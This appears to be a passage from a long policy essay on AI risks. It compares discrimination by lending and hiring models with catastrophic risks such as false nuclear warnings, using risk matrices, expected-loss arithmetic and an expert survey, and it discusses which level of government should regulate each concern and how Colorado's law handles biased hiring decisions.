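An intruder could remove the first safeguard by corrupting several sources at once. Suppose that in a crisis each of two warning systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If they fail independently, the chance that both raise one is 1 in a million. If a single intrusion can feed both systems the same false data, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, that chance is about a thousand times greater. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the systems share software.

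Nobody outside government can say how close AI is to doing this. Tamburrini argues from what such attacks could do and describes no case in which AI has broken into a nuclear command system. States keep the details of these systems secret, so outsiders can't test models against them the way AISI tests models against simulated networks. The PHP and Hugging Face incidents show that AI can help find serious flaws and break into a company. They are weak evidence about military systems, which may be isolated from the internet but may also contain old software that few people have examined.

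In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That addresses the fear of a machine launching missiles by itself, but it doesn't prevent a person from deciding to launch them based on false data.

AI could also help protect warning systems by finding flaws before an enemy does or by noticing that two sensors disagree. Whether it makes them safer depends partly on what commanders do with the time it saves. Someone is more likely to recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, if commanders use that time to check the warning rather than to launch sooner.

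## Comparing the two kinds of concern when setting priorities

A biased lending model harms people every year, while a false nuclear warning will probably harm nobody but could kill billions. Anyone dividing money or staff between such concerns has to weigh a frequent, limited harm against a rare, enormous one.

### The risk matrix

Companies often set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with the likelihood of each risk on one axis and its impact on the other. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that people who disagree about AI should use one too. They rate human extinction through runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact. They rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact, and the environmental effects of data centres as very likely, with a medium or low impact compared with industries such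 as construction. These ratings are only illustrations, and a proper analysis might change them.

A company can respond to a risk by tolerating it, reducing it, transferring it to someone else or ending the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher want responses to be proportionate and to fit together. Their example is a chemical company that faces spills now and the end of its carbon-intensive business later. Sensible managers would plan for both instead of arguing about which deserved attention.

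The comparison with a company is limited because a company has one board and one budget, while society has many of each, and the people who create a risk often don't bear it. For example, a bad lending model can harm the applicants who are refused instead of the lender, and the matrix would not show this.

The matrix also doesn't show how much more anyone could do about a risk, although the guidance that Sætra and Danaher cite lists "scope for further improvement in control" among the things to assess. Two risks in the same square may need very different responses if a cheap audit would halve one and nobody knows how to reduce the other. Each risk also appears at a single position, even if its likelihood is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

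Some critics reject the use of a risk matrix because they think choosing which risks to assess is already political. They have a point, since a matrix with one entry for discrimination and six for different kinds of runaway AI would skew the discussion before anyone estimated anything. Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics will never fill in a matrix with people whose motives they distrust, but still think it helps to separate how large a risk is from who gains when people talk about it.

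### Multiplying likelihood by loss

Expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, puts a very likely, moderate harm and an unlikely, enormous one on the same scale. A matrix does not show which of the two matters more.

Suppose discrimination costs a million people $2,000 each every year. The loss is certain, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If its probability is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, five times as much as from discrimination. If the probability is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1 billion, half as much as from discrimination. The expected losses are equal at 0.02%, or one catastrophe every 5,000 years on average.

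Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to settle how the two kinds of concern should rank. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if that probability were 0.1%, and 99.5% likely if it were 0.01%. Such a record would therefore barely help to tell the two probabilities apart, and AI would have changed greatly in the meantime.

Even a reliable ranking of expected losses would not be enough to decide where to spend more money, because that also depends on how much loss the money would prevent. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, and that spending $100 million a year on audits would prevent a fifth of the discrimination, saving $400 million a year. To reduce expected losses by as much, the same money would have to cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.096%. It might cut the probability by much more or not at all, and the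 people who spent it would probably never be able to tell.

### What 272 experts expected

Where there are no records to count, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 people they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

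The survey covered 24 risks, and experts judged the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and organisations would take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

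| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which developers release unsafe systems. The order in the table means little because the averages differ by only 0.05 points.

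The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, no risk fell below 5%, and five remained above 10%: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

Of the experts, 100 claimed expertise on unfair discrimination. It was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was no higher than 3.44. With pragmatic measures, its chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, the same range as for false information.

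A local concern could be rated "catastrophic" because the term covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, even if the harm was not global. For unequal treatment itself, the top level was systemic oppression on a global scale, and widespread discrimination was two levels lower. But MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm would reach, so discrimination could count as catastrophic because of its financial cost alone.

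If ten million people each lost $2,000 a year, the total would reach $100 billion in five years. Those ten million people are about 0.1% of humanity, so the concern would still be local. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased decisions much below $20 billion a year, which would also total $100 billion over five years.

Environmental harm can come close to the threshold in a similar way. The world's data centres emit 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and their emissions are rising. If each tonne does $100 of damage, five years of emissions at that rate do about $90 billion of damage. Yet those emissions warm the planet by less than a thousandth of a degree.

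The percentages are not enough to rank the risks by expected loss, because the catastrophes might differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion within five years has an expected cost of $10 billion, the same as the discrimination in the earlier example would cost over that period. If the loss were $10 trillion, the expected cost would be $1 trillion.

The percentages are probably also too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and each rated the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much worse events, such as 800 million deaths, a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Because those events are so much worse, the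 tournament figures don't show how far off the experts' figures are.

Like the risk matrix, the survey leaves out which measures would work and what they would cost, so it is better evidence of what worries specialists than of where money would do the most good.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In May 2023 many AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Sætra and Danaher quote the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who argued that research funding and attention are limited. The dispute depends largely on whether he is right.

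*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this has already happened in international policy, with speculative catastrophes dominating the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI despite a wealth of evidence on discrimination, exploited labour and environmental damage. Its review of 167 papers shows a wide range of concerns about present systems, but it was not designed to measure how governments divided their time.

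The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch makes a more specific case about money and influence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) report that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with a US senator who later became one of four leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They also think talking about extinction suits AI companies, because it lets them appear responsible without threatening their current business.

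In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. Depending on the experiment, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened.

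As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 points in the third, though the increase in the third was statistically doubtful. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

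Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a 0.11-point difference in the other direction, which could easily be chance. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

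*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats these experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes only that they are evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The narrower conclusion is right, because participants could give every harm the highest rating, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to each of two causes. If it moved $3 million from auditing lenders to research on runaway AI, the audits would lose that money even if the public became more worried about bias. A few officials and donors make such decisions over several years, and an experiment with headlines can't show how they behave.

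*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the best analysis of the distraction argument as it applies to institutions. Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into premises and ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They point out that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people, but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

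Their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The evidence does show that legislators kept working on present harms, and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions is a later example. But nobody knows whether legislators would have done more if they had heard less about extinction. AlgorithmWatch's case has the same weakness, because money given to safety research might not have gone to work on discrimination otherwise. Better evidence would come from following the same funders and legislative committees over time to see whether they cut back on one subject as they took up the other.

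Campaigners focused on extinction risk from AI may have their own reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some policies could also serve both sides. Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as possible areas of agreement, although some critics of the extinction debate don't want an alliance.

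### Whether present harms make catastrophe more likely

Setting priorities would be less contentious if reducing present harms also reduced the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can magnify other dangers to humanity through its effects on politics and society, even if nobody builds a runaway AI. Loi and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which human rights violations erode democracy, society becomes worse at coordinating, and it therefore fails to deal with a threat to its existence. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as an AI with harmful goals.

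The mechanism is believable. During a pandemic, for example, a government needs people to trust its advice, and people may not trust it if the government's software has wrongly refused them benefits. But any of the three steps might not happen. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 12.5% chance, and if each had a 10% chance, the chain would have a 0.1% chance. No one has measured any of these probabilities for AI. The 2022 paper calls itself a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later work, and Loi and colleagues accept that their claim needs empirical research.

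Even a small effect could matter, however. Suppose present harms raised the yearly probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.105%. That would add $500 million a year to the expected cost of those harms, a quarter of the $2 billion that the discrimination costs directly. The argument is probably stronger for false information than for a biased lending model, because false information directly affects how a society makes decisions. It is also risky for opponents of discrimination to rely on this argument. If the link to catastrophe turned out to be weak, they would seem to have lost their case, even though the people refused loans would still have been wronged.

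### Discrimination over a lifetime

Counting people at one moment, as Tamburrini's definitions do, can make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose biased software wrongly refuses 2% of adults something important each year, and that it picks different people at random every time. Over a working life of 40 years, the share of people it would wrong at least once is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

More than half of humanity would suffer the wrong at some point, yet the concern would still count as local because it never affects more than 2% of people in any year.

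The software might instead refuse the same 2% every year. Then only 2% of people would ever be refused, but each of them would be refused 40 times. A single loan refusal is often a setback, but that many in a row could determine how someone lives. Systemic rejection is closer to this second pattern. An expert in the Delphi study put the chance of severe harm at 30%, partly because whole groups might lose access to jobs, housing and health care at the same time, with disadvantages that compound over the years.

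One remedy is to count how long people are affected as well as how many. If a global concern, such as most websites failing for a month, disrupted the lives of 60% of the world's people, the average would be 0.05 years of disruption per person. If a local concern, such as discrimination, affected 2% of people throughout each of 40 years, the average would be 0.8 years per person, 16 times as much.

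The objection is therefore right about size, but that is not a good reason to call discrimination global. The definition still helps show whether a harm reaches most people together, which affects who has to respond and how quickly, but it shouldn't be used to decide which concern comes first. An agency comparing the two kinds of concern should ask how long the harm lasts and whether it keeps falling on the same people.

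### Rights and totals

Some people object to any comparison that adds up losses, however careful it is. Suppose a bank's biased model saves it $50 million a year but wrongly costs 1,000 applicants $2,000 each. The applicants lose $2 million, so the total favours keeping the model. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to suffer discrimination will say the bank's savings don't justify keeping it.

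Totals also leave out how a loss is distributed. A loss of $10 trillion, divided equally among everyone on Earth, would be about $1,200 each, less than each victim of discrimination loses in the earlier example. A real catastrophe would not spread its losses so evenly, but no one can tell from the total alone whether it ruined a few countries or slightly inconvenienced everyone.

Loi and colleagues take this objection furthest. They argue that expected-value calculations can't give proper weight to dignity and justice, and that the problem becomes extreme when the calculations include future generations. If a trillion people might live in the future, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a billion counts as much as saving 1,000 lives. Almost any present wrong would look minor beside a project that claimed to reduce the probability by slightly more, and nobody could check the claim.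 Loi and colleagues object to treating a guess as a measurement and letting it override everything else. They don't deny that future people matter, and AlgorithmWatch itself develops systematic assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights.

Rights alone aren't enough to set priorities either. A nuclear war would violate the right to life of everyone it killed, so both kinds of concern involve rights. Protecting rights also costs money. A regulator that can afford 50 audits has to choose which lenders to examine, and it would be odd to ignore how many people each lender refuses.

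It helps to distinguish committing a wrong from failing to prevent one. A public agency that finds its own software discriminates should stop using it, even if only a dozen people are affected and the staff who fix it could have worked on a larger problem. Deciding how much to spend on preventing discrimination by others, and how much on preventing a pandemic or a war, is a different kind of choice. It is reasonable to use numbers to make that choice, as long as whoever uses them says which ones are guesses.

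## Choosing the level of government for each concern

The right level of government for a concern depends more on how far one government's choice affects people elsewhere, and on whether that government can carry out its choice, than on how many people the concern affects. A local concern does not always belong with local government. If a bank's credit model treats applicants unfairly, the people it harms may all live in one city, but the city council probably lacks the power and the staff to inspect the model. A data centre's carbon emissions are a global concern, but a town can deal with the noise of its turbines without a global body.

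### Subsidiarity and spillovers

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter adequately should handle it. European Union law applies this principle everywhere except in the few areas reserved for the Union alone. The Union may act only if its member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union can do it better. The second condition matters because moving a problem from a national government to a higher body helps only if the higher body can do more about it.

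Economists reach a similar principle. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, recommends assigning each service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs. A spillover is a benefit or harm from one jurisdiction's choice that falls on people outside it. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, give the example of people who visit parks in the next town. That town counts only its own residents' enjoyment when it decides how much to spend, so it spends too little. A central government can correct this with a matching grant, which adds a set amount to every dollar the town spends. The grant should increase with the size of the spillover.

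Oates's decentralisation theorem, from 1972, covers services without spillovers. If local and central governments have the same costs, letting each place choose its own best level of service is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, and better if people in different places want different things. The theorem assumes that a central government would treat every place alike. Oates expects this because central officials rarely know what people in each place want and, even if they did, voters would press for equal treatment.

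Critics of decentralisation fear a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. Oates found little evidence of one. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states, and none of the studies he cites found that spending on pollution control fell or the environment got worse. But that is only one country and one decade, and the owner of a planned data centre may be able to choose between countries as well as states.

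### A model with two regions

A small model shows how large a spillover has to be before one rule for everyone beats separate rules. Two regions each choose how strictly to regulate some use of AI. With strictness xᵢ at home and xⱼ in the other region, region i gains aᵢ(xᵢ + s·xⱼ) and loses xᵢ²/2, where aᵢ is the value to its people of a unit of strictness at home. The spillover s, between 0 and 1, is the value to them of a unit in the other region as a fraction of the value of a unit at home. In this example, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1.

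1. If the regions choose separately, each adds strictness until another unit would cost more than its own people gain. Another unit costs x, so region 1 chooses 3 and region 2 chooses 1.
2. Counting the gains in both regions, a unit in region 1 is worth 3 + s and a unit in region 2 is worth 1 + 3s. These are also the best levels of strictness.
3. A region that is d units away from its best level causes a loss of d²/2. Separate choices fall short by s and by 3s, so together they lose s²/2 + 9s²/2 = 5s².
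4. The best single rule is halfway between the two best levels, at 2 + 2s. Each region is then 1 − s away from its best level, and the total loss is (1 − s)².

Separate rules are better when 5s² is less than (1 − s)², which holds when s is below 1/(1 + √5), or about 0.31.

A central government could also set a minimum and let regions exceed it. If it sets the minimum at region 2's best level, region 1 stays at 3 and the remaining loss is s²/2, a tenth of the loss under separate choices. Once s passes about 0.59, the best minimum binds both regions, so it is the same as the single rule.

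| Spillover (s) | Loss with separate rules | Loss with one rule | Loss with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.31 depends on how different the regions are. If their values of a were 3 and 2, separate rules would be better only until s reached 0.16. Even if region 2 gained nothing from strictness, they would be better only until s reached 0.41. Agrawal and colleagues describe a richer model by Besley and Coate (2003) with the same pattern, in which local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central choice when they are strong.

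When s is 0.5, moving from separate rules to the single rule raises the total net gain from 8 to 9, but region 1's gain rises from 6 to 9 while region 2's falls from 2 to 0. Region 2 would refuse the move unless region 1 paid it at least 2, which region 1 could do out of its extra 3.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the central government picks the best single rule, but a rule that needs every region's consent may settle at the level the least willing region would have chosen anyway. A single rule of 1 does worse than separate choices at every value of s, and the gap widens as s grows, because region 2 loses the benefit of region 1's stricter rule. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) makes the related point that larger spillovers can favour decentralisation when separate governments would spend more than a central one.

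Companies may also capture a regulator, getting it to serve them instead of the public. With a central regulator, they have only one office to lobby, and success there weakens the rule everywhere. But a small local regulator may be easier to overwhelm, so the risk of capture does not clearly favor either central or local regulation.

A single rule may have no effect unless it is enforced. Suppose s is 0.5 and the single rule is 3, but region 2 ignores it and stays at 1. The result is the same as if the regions had chosen separately, since region 1 would have chosen 3 anyway. A region may also have weak rules because it has no trained auditors, even if its people care a great deal about discrimination. Such a region needs money and training more than a stricter rule from a higher level of government.

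Finally, a central government could set different rules for different places. With s at 0.5, it could require a strictness of 3.5 in region 1 and 2.5 in region 2 without any loss. Matching grants would have the same effect if they paid region 1 an extra 0.5 for each unit of strictness and region 2 an extra 1.5. Oates's doubts about information and equal treatment apply to both methods, but they are weaker when an agency can measure the spillover, as it can with carbon dioxide.

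### Ostrom's case for many centres

Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, thought that the choice between local and central government was too simple. In a polycentric system, many bodies act independently but adjust to one another within a general set of rules. Ostrom and her colleagues developed the idea by studying American cities, where reformers thought the many overlapping governments were chaotic. When they studied policing and other services, they found that large units were useful for some tasks and small ones for others.

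Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, applied this to a global problem. Ostrom argued that many groups manage shared resources when their members can communicate, trust one another and check who is keeping to the agreement. This challenges the usual theory that nobody will cut emissions without an outside authority, because everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they cut their own emissions. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, good forest conditions were more closely linked to regular monitoring by the group itself than to how well organised the group was or how much it depended on the forest.

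She also pointed out that cutting emissions has local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower heating bills. When Berkeley, California, offered to finance solar panels and let owners repay the cost through their property taxes, applicants claimed all $1.5 million of the pilot money within ten minutes.

Large governments can fail badly, too. In the late 1980s Newfoundland's cod fishers warned that the stock was close to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own flawed model, and the stock collapsed in 1992. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, refrigerant makers could sell credits for destroying a greenhouse gas called HFC-23. The credits became so valuable that some firms made more of the gas just to destroy it. Buyers paid over €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

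Ostrom accepted that the world needs global climate policy, and that local efforts can drive polluters elsewhere, create inconsistent rules and let some countries benefit without contributing. Her main argument was that waiting for a global agreement wastes time in which smaller governments could act and learn. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* takes her argument further and lists six advantages, including competition between decision makers and greater legitimacy. But *A Polycentric Approach to Global Climate Governance* describes existing climate governance as largely uncoordinated. A system with many centres also needs someone to add up what they achieve.

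Her argument works best when local benefits give people a reason to act, as cleaner air does for the neighbours of a gas-powered data centre. A city gains much less from persuading a local company not to release a dangerous model if a company abroad is about to release a similar one.

### Barrett's types of global public good

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by whose contribution determines how much the world gets. He does not discuss AI, so the last column below extends his scheme to it.

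| Type | What the world gets depends on | Barrett's example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Cutting greenhouse gases | Cutting data-centre emissions |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | Keeping a dangerous model from being released |
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Inventing a polio vaccine | Finding a repair for widely used software |

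When a good depends on countries' total effort, as with cutting emissions, each country is tempted to free ride because it bears the cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. A weakest-link good requires every relevant country to take part. Smallpox could have spread again from any country that still had it, so rich countries had good reason to help poor ones eliminate it. Eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. A single best effort needs no agreement among countries if one country gains enough to pay for it alone. The United States developed polio vaccines for its own use, and other countries then used them.

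Incentives matter as much as the type of concern. Countries can easily agree on which side of the road to drive on, since none gains by being the exception, but they find it much harder to keep a promise when each would gain by breaking it while the others kept theirs. Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* treats this kind of mutual restraint separately, as agreeing on what states ought not to do. A promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons falls into this category.

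*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) argues that states are fairly good at coordinating but bad at enforcing agreements on one another. A treaty is therefore more likely to succeed if it makes joining worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid the extra costs of developing countries that joined.

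### Four AI concerns and their levels

A bank's credit model has little effect outside the country where it is used. The bank and its applicants are usually subject to the same law, and people in other countries gain little when that country inspects its banks. This favours letting local governments decide, but few cities could audit a lender. A national financial regulator should therefore usually lead, or a state regulator where states license lenders. City officials can still collect complaints and explain which neighbourhoods have a history of exclusion. An international body would know less about that history and could add little beyond sharing methods.

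A hiring tool sold worldwide is harder to assign to a level of government, although the concern is still local. If the vendor sells the same model everywhere, a regulator that makes it remove a bias also helps applicants in other countries. The spillover from testing and repair is therefore close to 1, and each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Compensation for a rejected applicant has almost no spillover. Different tasks within one concern can therefore belong at different levels. National or regional regulators should share test methods and jointly demand the vendor's records, while the law where the applicant lives should determine what is unlawful and what the applicant receives.

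The tool may still need separate tests if the vendor, like pymetrics, trains a different model for each client. A joint inspection of pymetrics would have been most useful for examining what the models shared, such as the games and the stored results.

Data-centre emissions are a total-effort problem, and carbon dioxide has a spillover of 1 because it has the same effect wherever it is emitted. An international agreement should set the overall limits, and national governments should implement them, since they control taxes and power grids. Local authorities are better placed to handle noise, water and traffic. Air pollution falls in between because it can cross state borders, as it may from Southaven into Tennessee, so a state board that counted only the harm to its own residents would be too lenient.

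Controlling dangerous open-weight models is a weakest-link problem because once one developer has released a model, strict rules in every other country cannot undo the release. Only countries whose developers can build such a model need strict rules, though, and at present there are few of them. An agreement among those governments would be easier to reach than a treaty with nearly two hundred members, but it would have to add members as the necessary skill and computing power spread.

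Unlike a rule about which side of the road to drive on, such an agreement would need inspections and some penalty for cheating, because a country might gain customers and influence by releasing a model when the others held back. Governments should also prepare for the agreement to fail. If such a model could exploit a software flaw, one team can find a repair for everyone, as happened with PHP, but every organisation that runs the software must install it. National cyber agencies can help organisations that have no security team.

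### Separate institutions or shared ones

Separate institutions could govern local and global concerns. This would allow each to specialise, which matters because someone who audits lenders probably knows little about pathogens. Most international bodies already specialise, as the World Health Organization does in disease and the UN Security Council does in peace. But some problems extend beyond one institution's remit. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' volume suggests that the eradication of smallpox may have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no authority to arrange. With AI, two institutions might examine the same general-purpose model for different reasons, and each might miss what the other had learned.

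A single framework for both kinds would avoid that. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI. They ask whether one global institution should oversee a set of AI issues or many bodies should share them, but most of their arguments also apply here.

They find that a central body has more power and lower costs than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators keep trade measures out of environmental treaties for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases. Holding dozens of separate meetings also excludes poorer states and campaign groups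 that cannot afford to attend them all.

Centralisation is slow, however. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38%. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, and the United States left anyway. (It has since rejoined and left again.)

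Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of the design matter more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They mention the possibility of centralising only a group of linked, high-risk issues, such as AI in cyberwarfare and other military uses. Until a good design exists, they call for monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill the gaps.

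Later work has put more weight on the need for a central authority. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2025) considers an argument that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people need a government to keep the peace between them. Applied to AI, the argument is that states competing without a higher authority will put their own interests ahead of shared standards, so a global authority should oversee the technology. Coeckelbergh suggests combining this practical argument with a moral one, but doubts that much will succeed while nationalism is so strong.

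The Hobbesian argument explains well why restraint is difficult, but it is less convincing as a case for one authority over all of AI, because the risk of war is no reason for that authority to audit a bank in Lisbon. Barrett adds that peoples and governments want different things, so a world government would inevitably favour some over others. For global dangers, an agreement on a few specific limits seems easier to achieve than a world government, and easier to repair if it goes wrong.

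The remaining option is multi-level governance, in which local, national, regional and international bodies share authority over one subject. They could use common definitions, test methods and incident records, and a different body could lead on each concern. This fits the four cases best. It also matches the model, where a common minimum with room for stricter rules did at least as well as either a single rule or separate rules.

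The weakness of this arrangement is that every level can wait for another to act. Each task therefore needs a named lead and a named backup to step in if the lead does nothing. The arrangement will also cost more to run than a single body, and small countries may need to share staff to take part.

### Equality as a universal right

Some people object that equality is a universal right, so protection from a biased model should not depend on where an applicant lives. This is a serious problem for the two-region model, because region 2's a of 1 might reflect a majority that cares little about discrimination against a minority. If properly counting the minority's interests would raise a to 3, then region 2's chosen strictness of 1 is two units too low. This causes a loss of 2 even without spillover, and a single rule of 3 would remove it.

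The objection therefore justifies a common minimum that no local majority can vote away. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) says that societies understand fairness differently but denies that all systems of values are equally good. It describes a Saudi government service that texted a woman's male guardian when she travelled abroad. The service was unfair to the women even though the software worked as intended and complied with local law.

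A universal right does not, however, require identical rules or a world regulator. The right to life is universal, but local police investigate murders. Surnames served as a proxy for race in the St George's program, while in India a surname may reveal caste, so testing for the same groups everywhere would miss some of the people the test is meant to protect. The minimum should be that no one may lose a job or a loan because of a trait like race or caste. Each country can then decide which groups to test for and how to prove a violation, as long as its courts actually hear the cases.

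### Whether global standards favour powerful states

The opposite objection is that global standards would impose the values of powerful states on everyone else. In the history of patents and copyright, for example, the choice of forum helped determine whose rules won. Developing countries wanted to discuss the subject in a UN trade body, but developed countries resisted and moved it to other organisations until it reached the World Trade Organization, as Cihon and colleagues recount.

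Coeckelbergh applies this worry to AI ethics. International documents usually start from human rights, but Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and some cultures give more weight to the community than to individual privacy. He would keep a shared minimum but reach it through dialogue instead of fixing it in advance, and let countries interpret it differently.

That is a sensible answer, but it doesn't settle who speaks for a culture. A government that says its people do not value privacy may just want to watch them. Hagerty and Rubinov also warn against attributing too much to culture. In one of their examples, a doctor in California assumed that a Mexican immigrant's beliefs were keeping him from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic, when in fact the father was a bus driver who could not afford to miss work.

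Weaker countries would be subject to foreign values even without global standards. A hiring tool, for example, reflects its developer's ideas about what makes a good employee, and a country that uses the tool with no say over it adopts those ideas too. Common standards could give such countries more influence if the countries help write them.

The objection is strongest for limits on open-weight models. The countries that already have the best closed models would lose least, while others might lose the tools they use to build their own defences. If richer countries want such limits, they should offer something in return, as they did when they paid developing countries to give up ozone-destroying gases. They could start by offering secure access to good defensive models.

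## Applying the law to discriminatory decisions

The law offers some protection to people rejected by a biased tool, but most of it works only if they take action themselves. Suppose a 52-year-old woman in Denver applies for an office job in January 2027. The employer's software gives her a low score, and she is rejected by email. Colorado's new law covers more of what should happen next than most American laws do.

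### Notice, explanation and human review

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer's first duty is to tell applicants clearly beforehand if a tool will materially influence its decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough, so an applicant may never read the notice.

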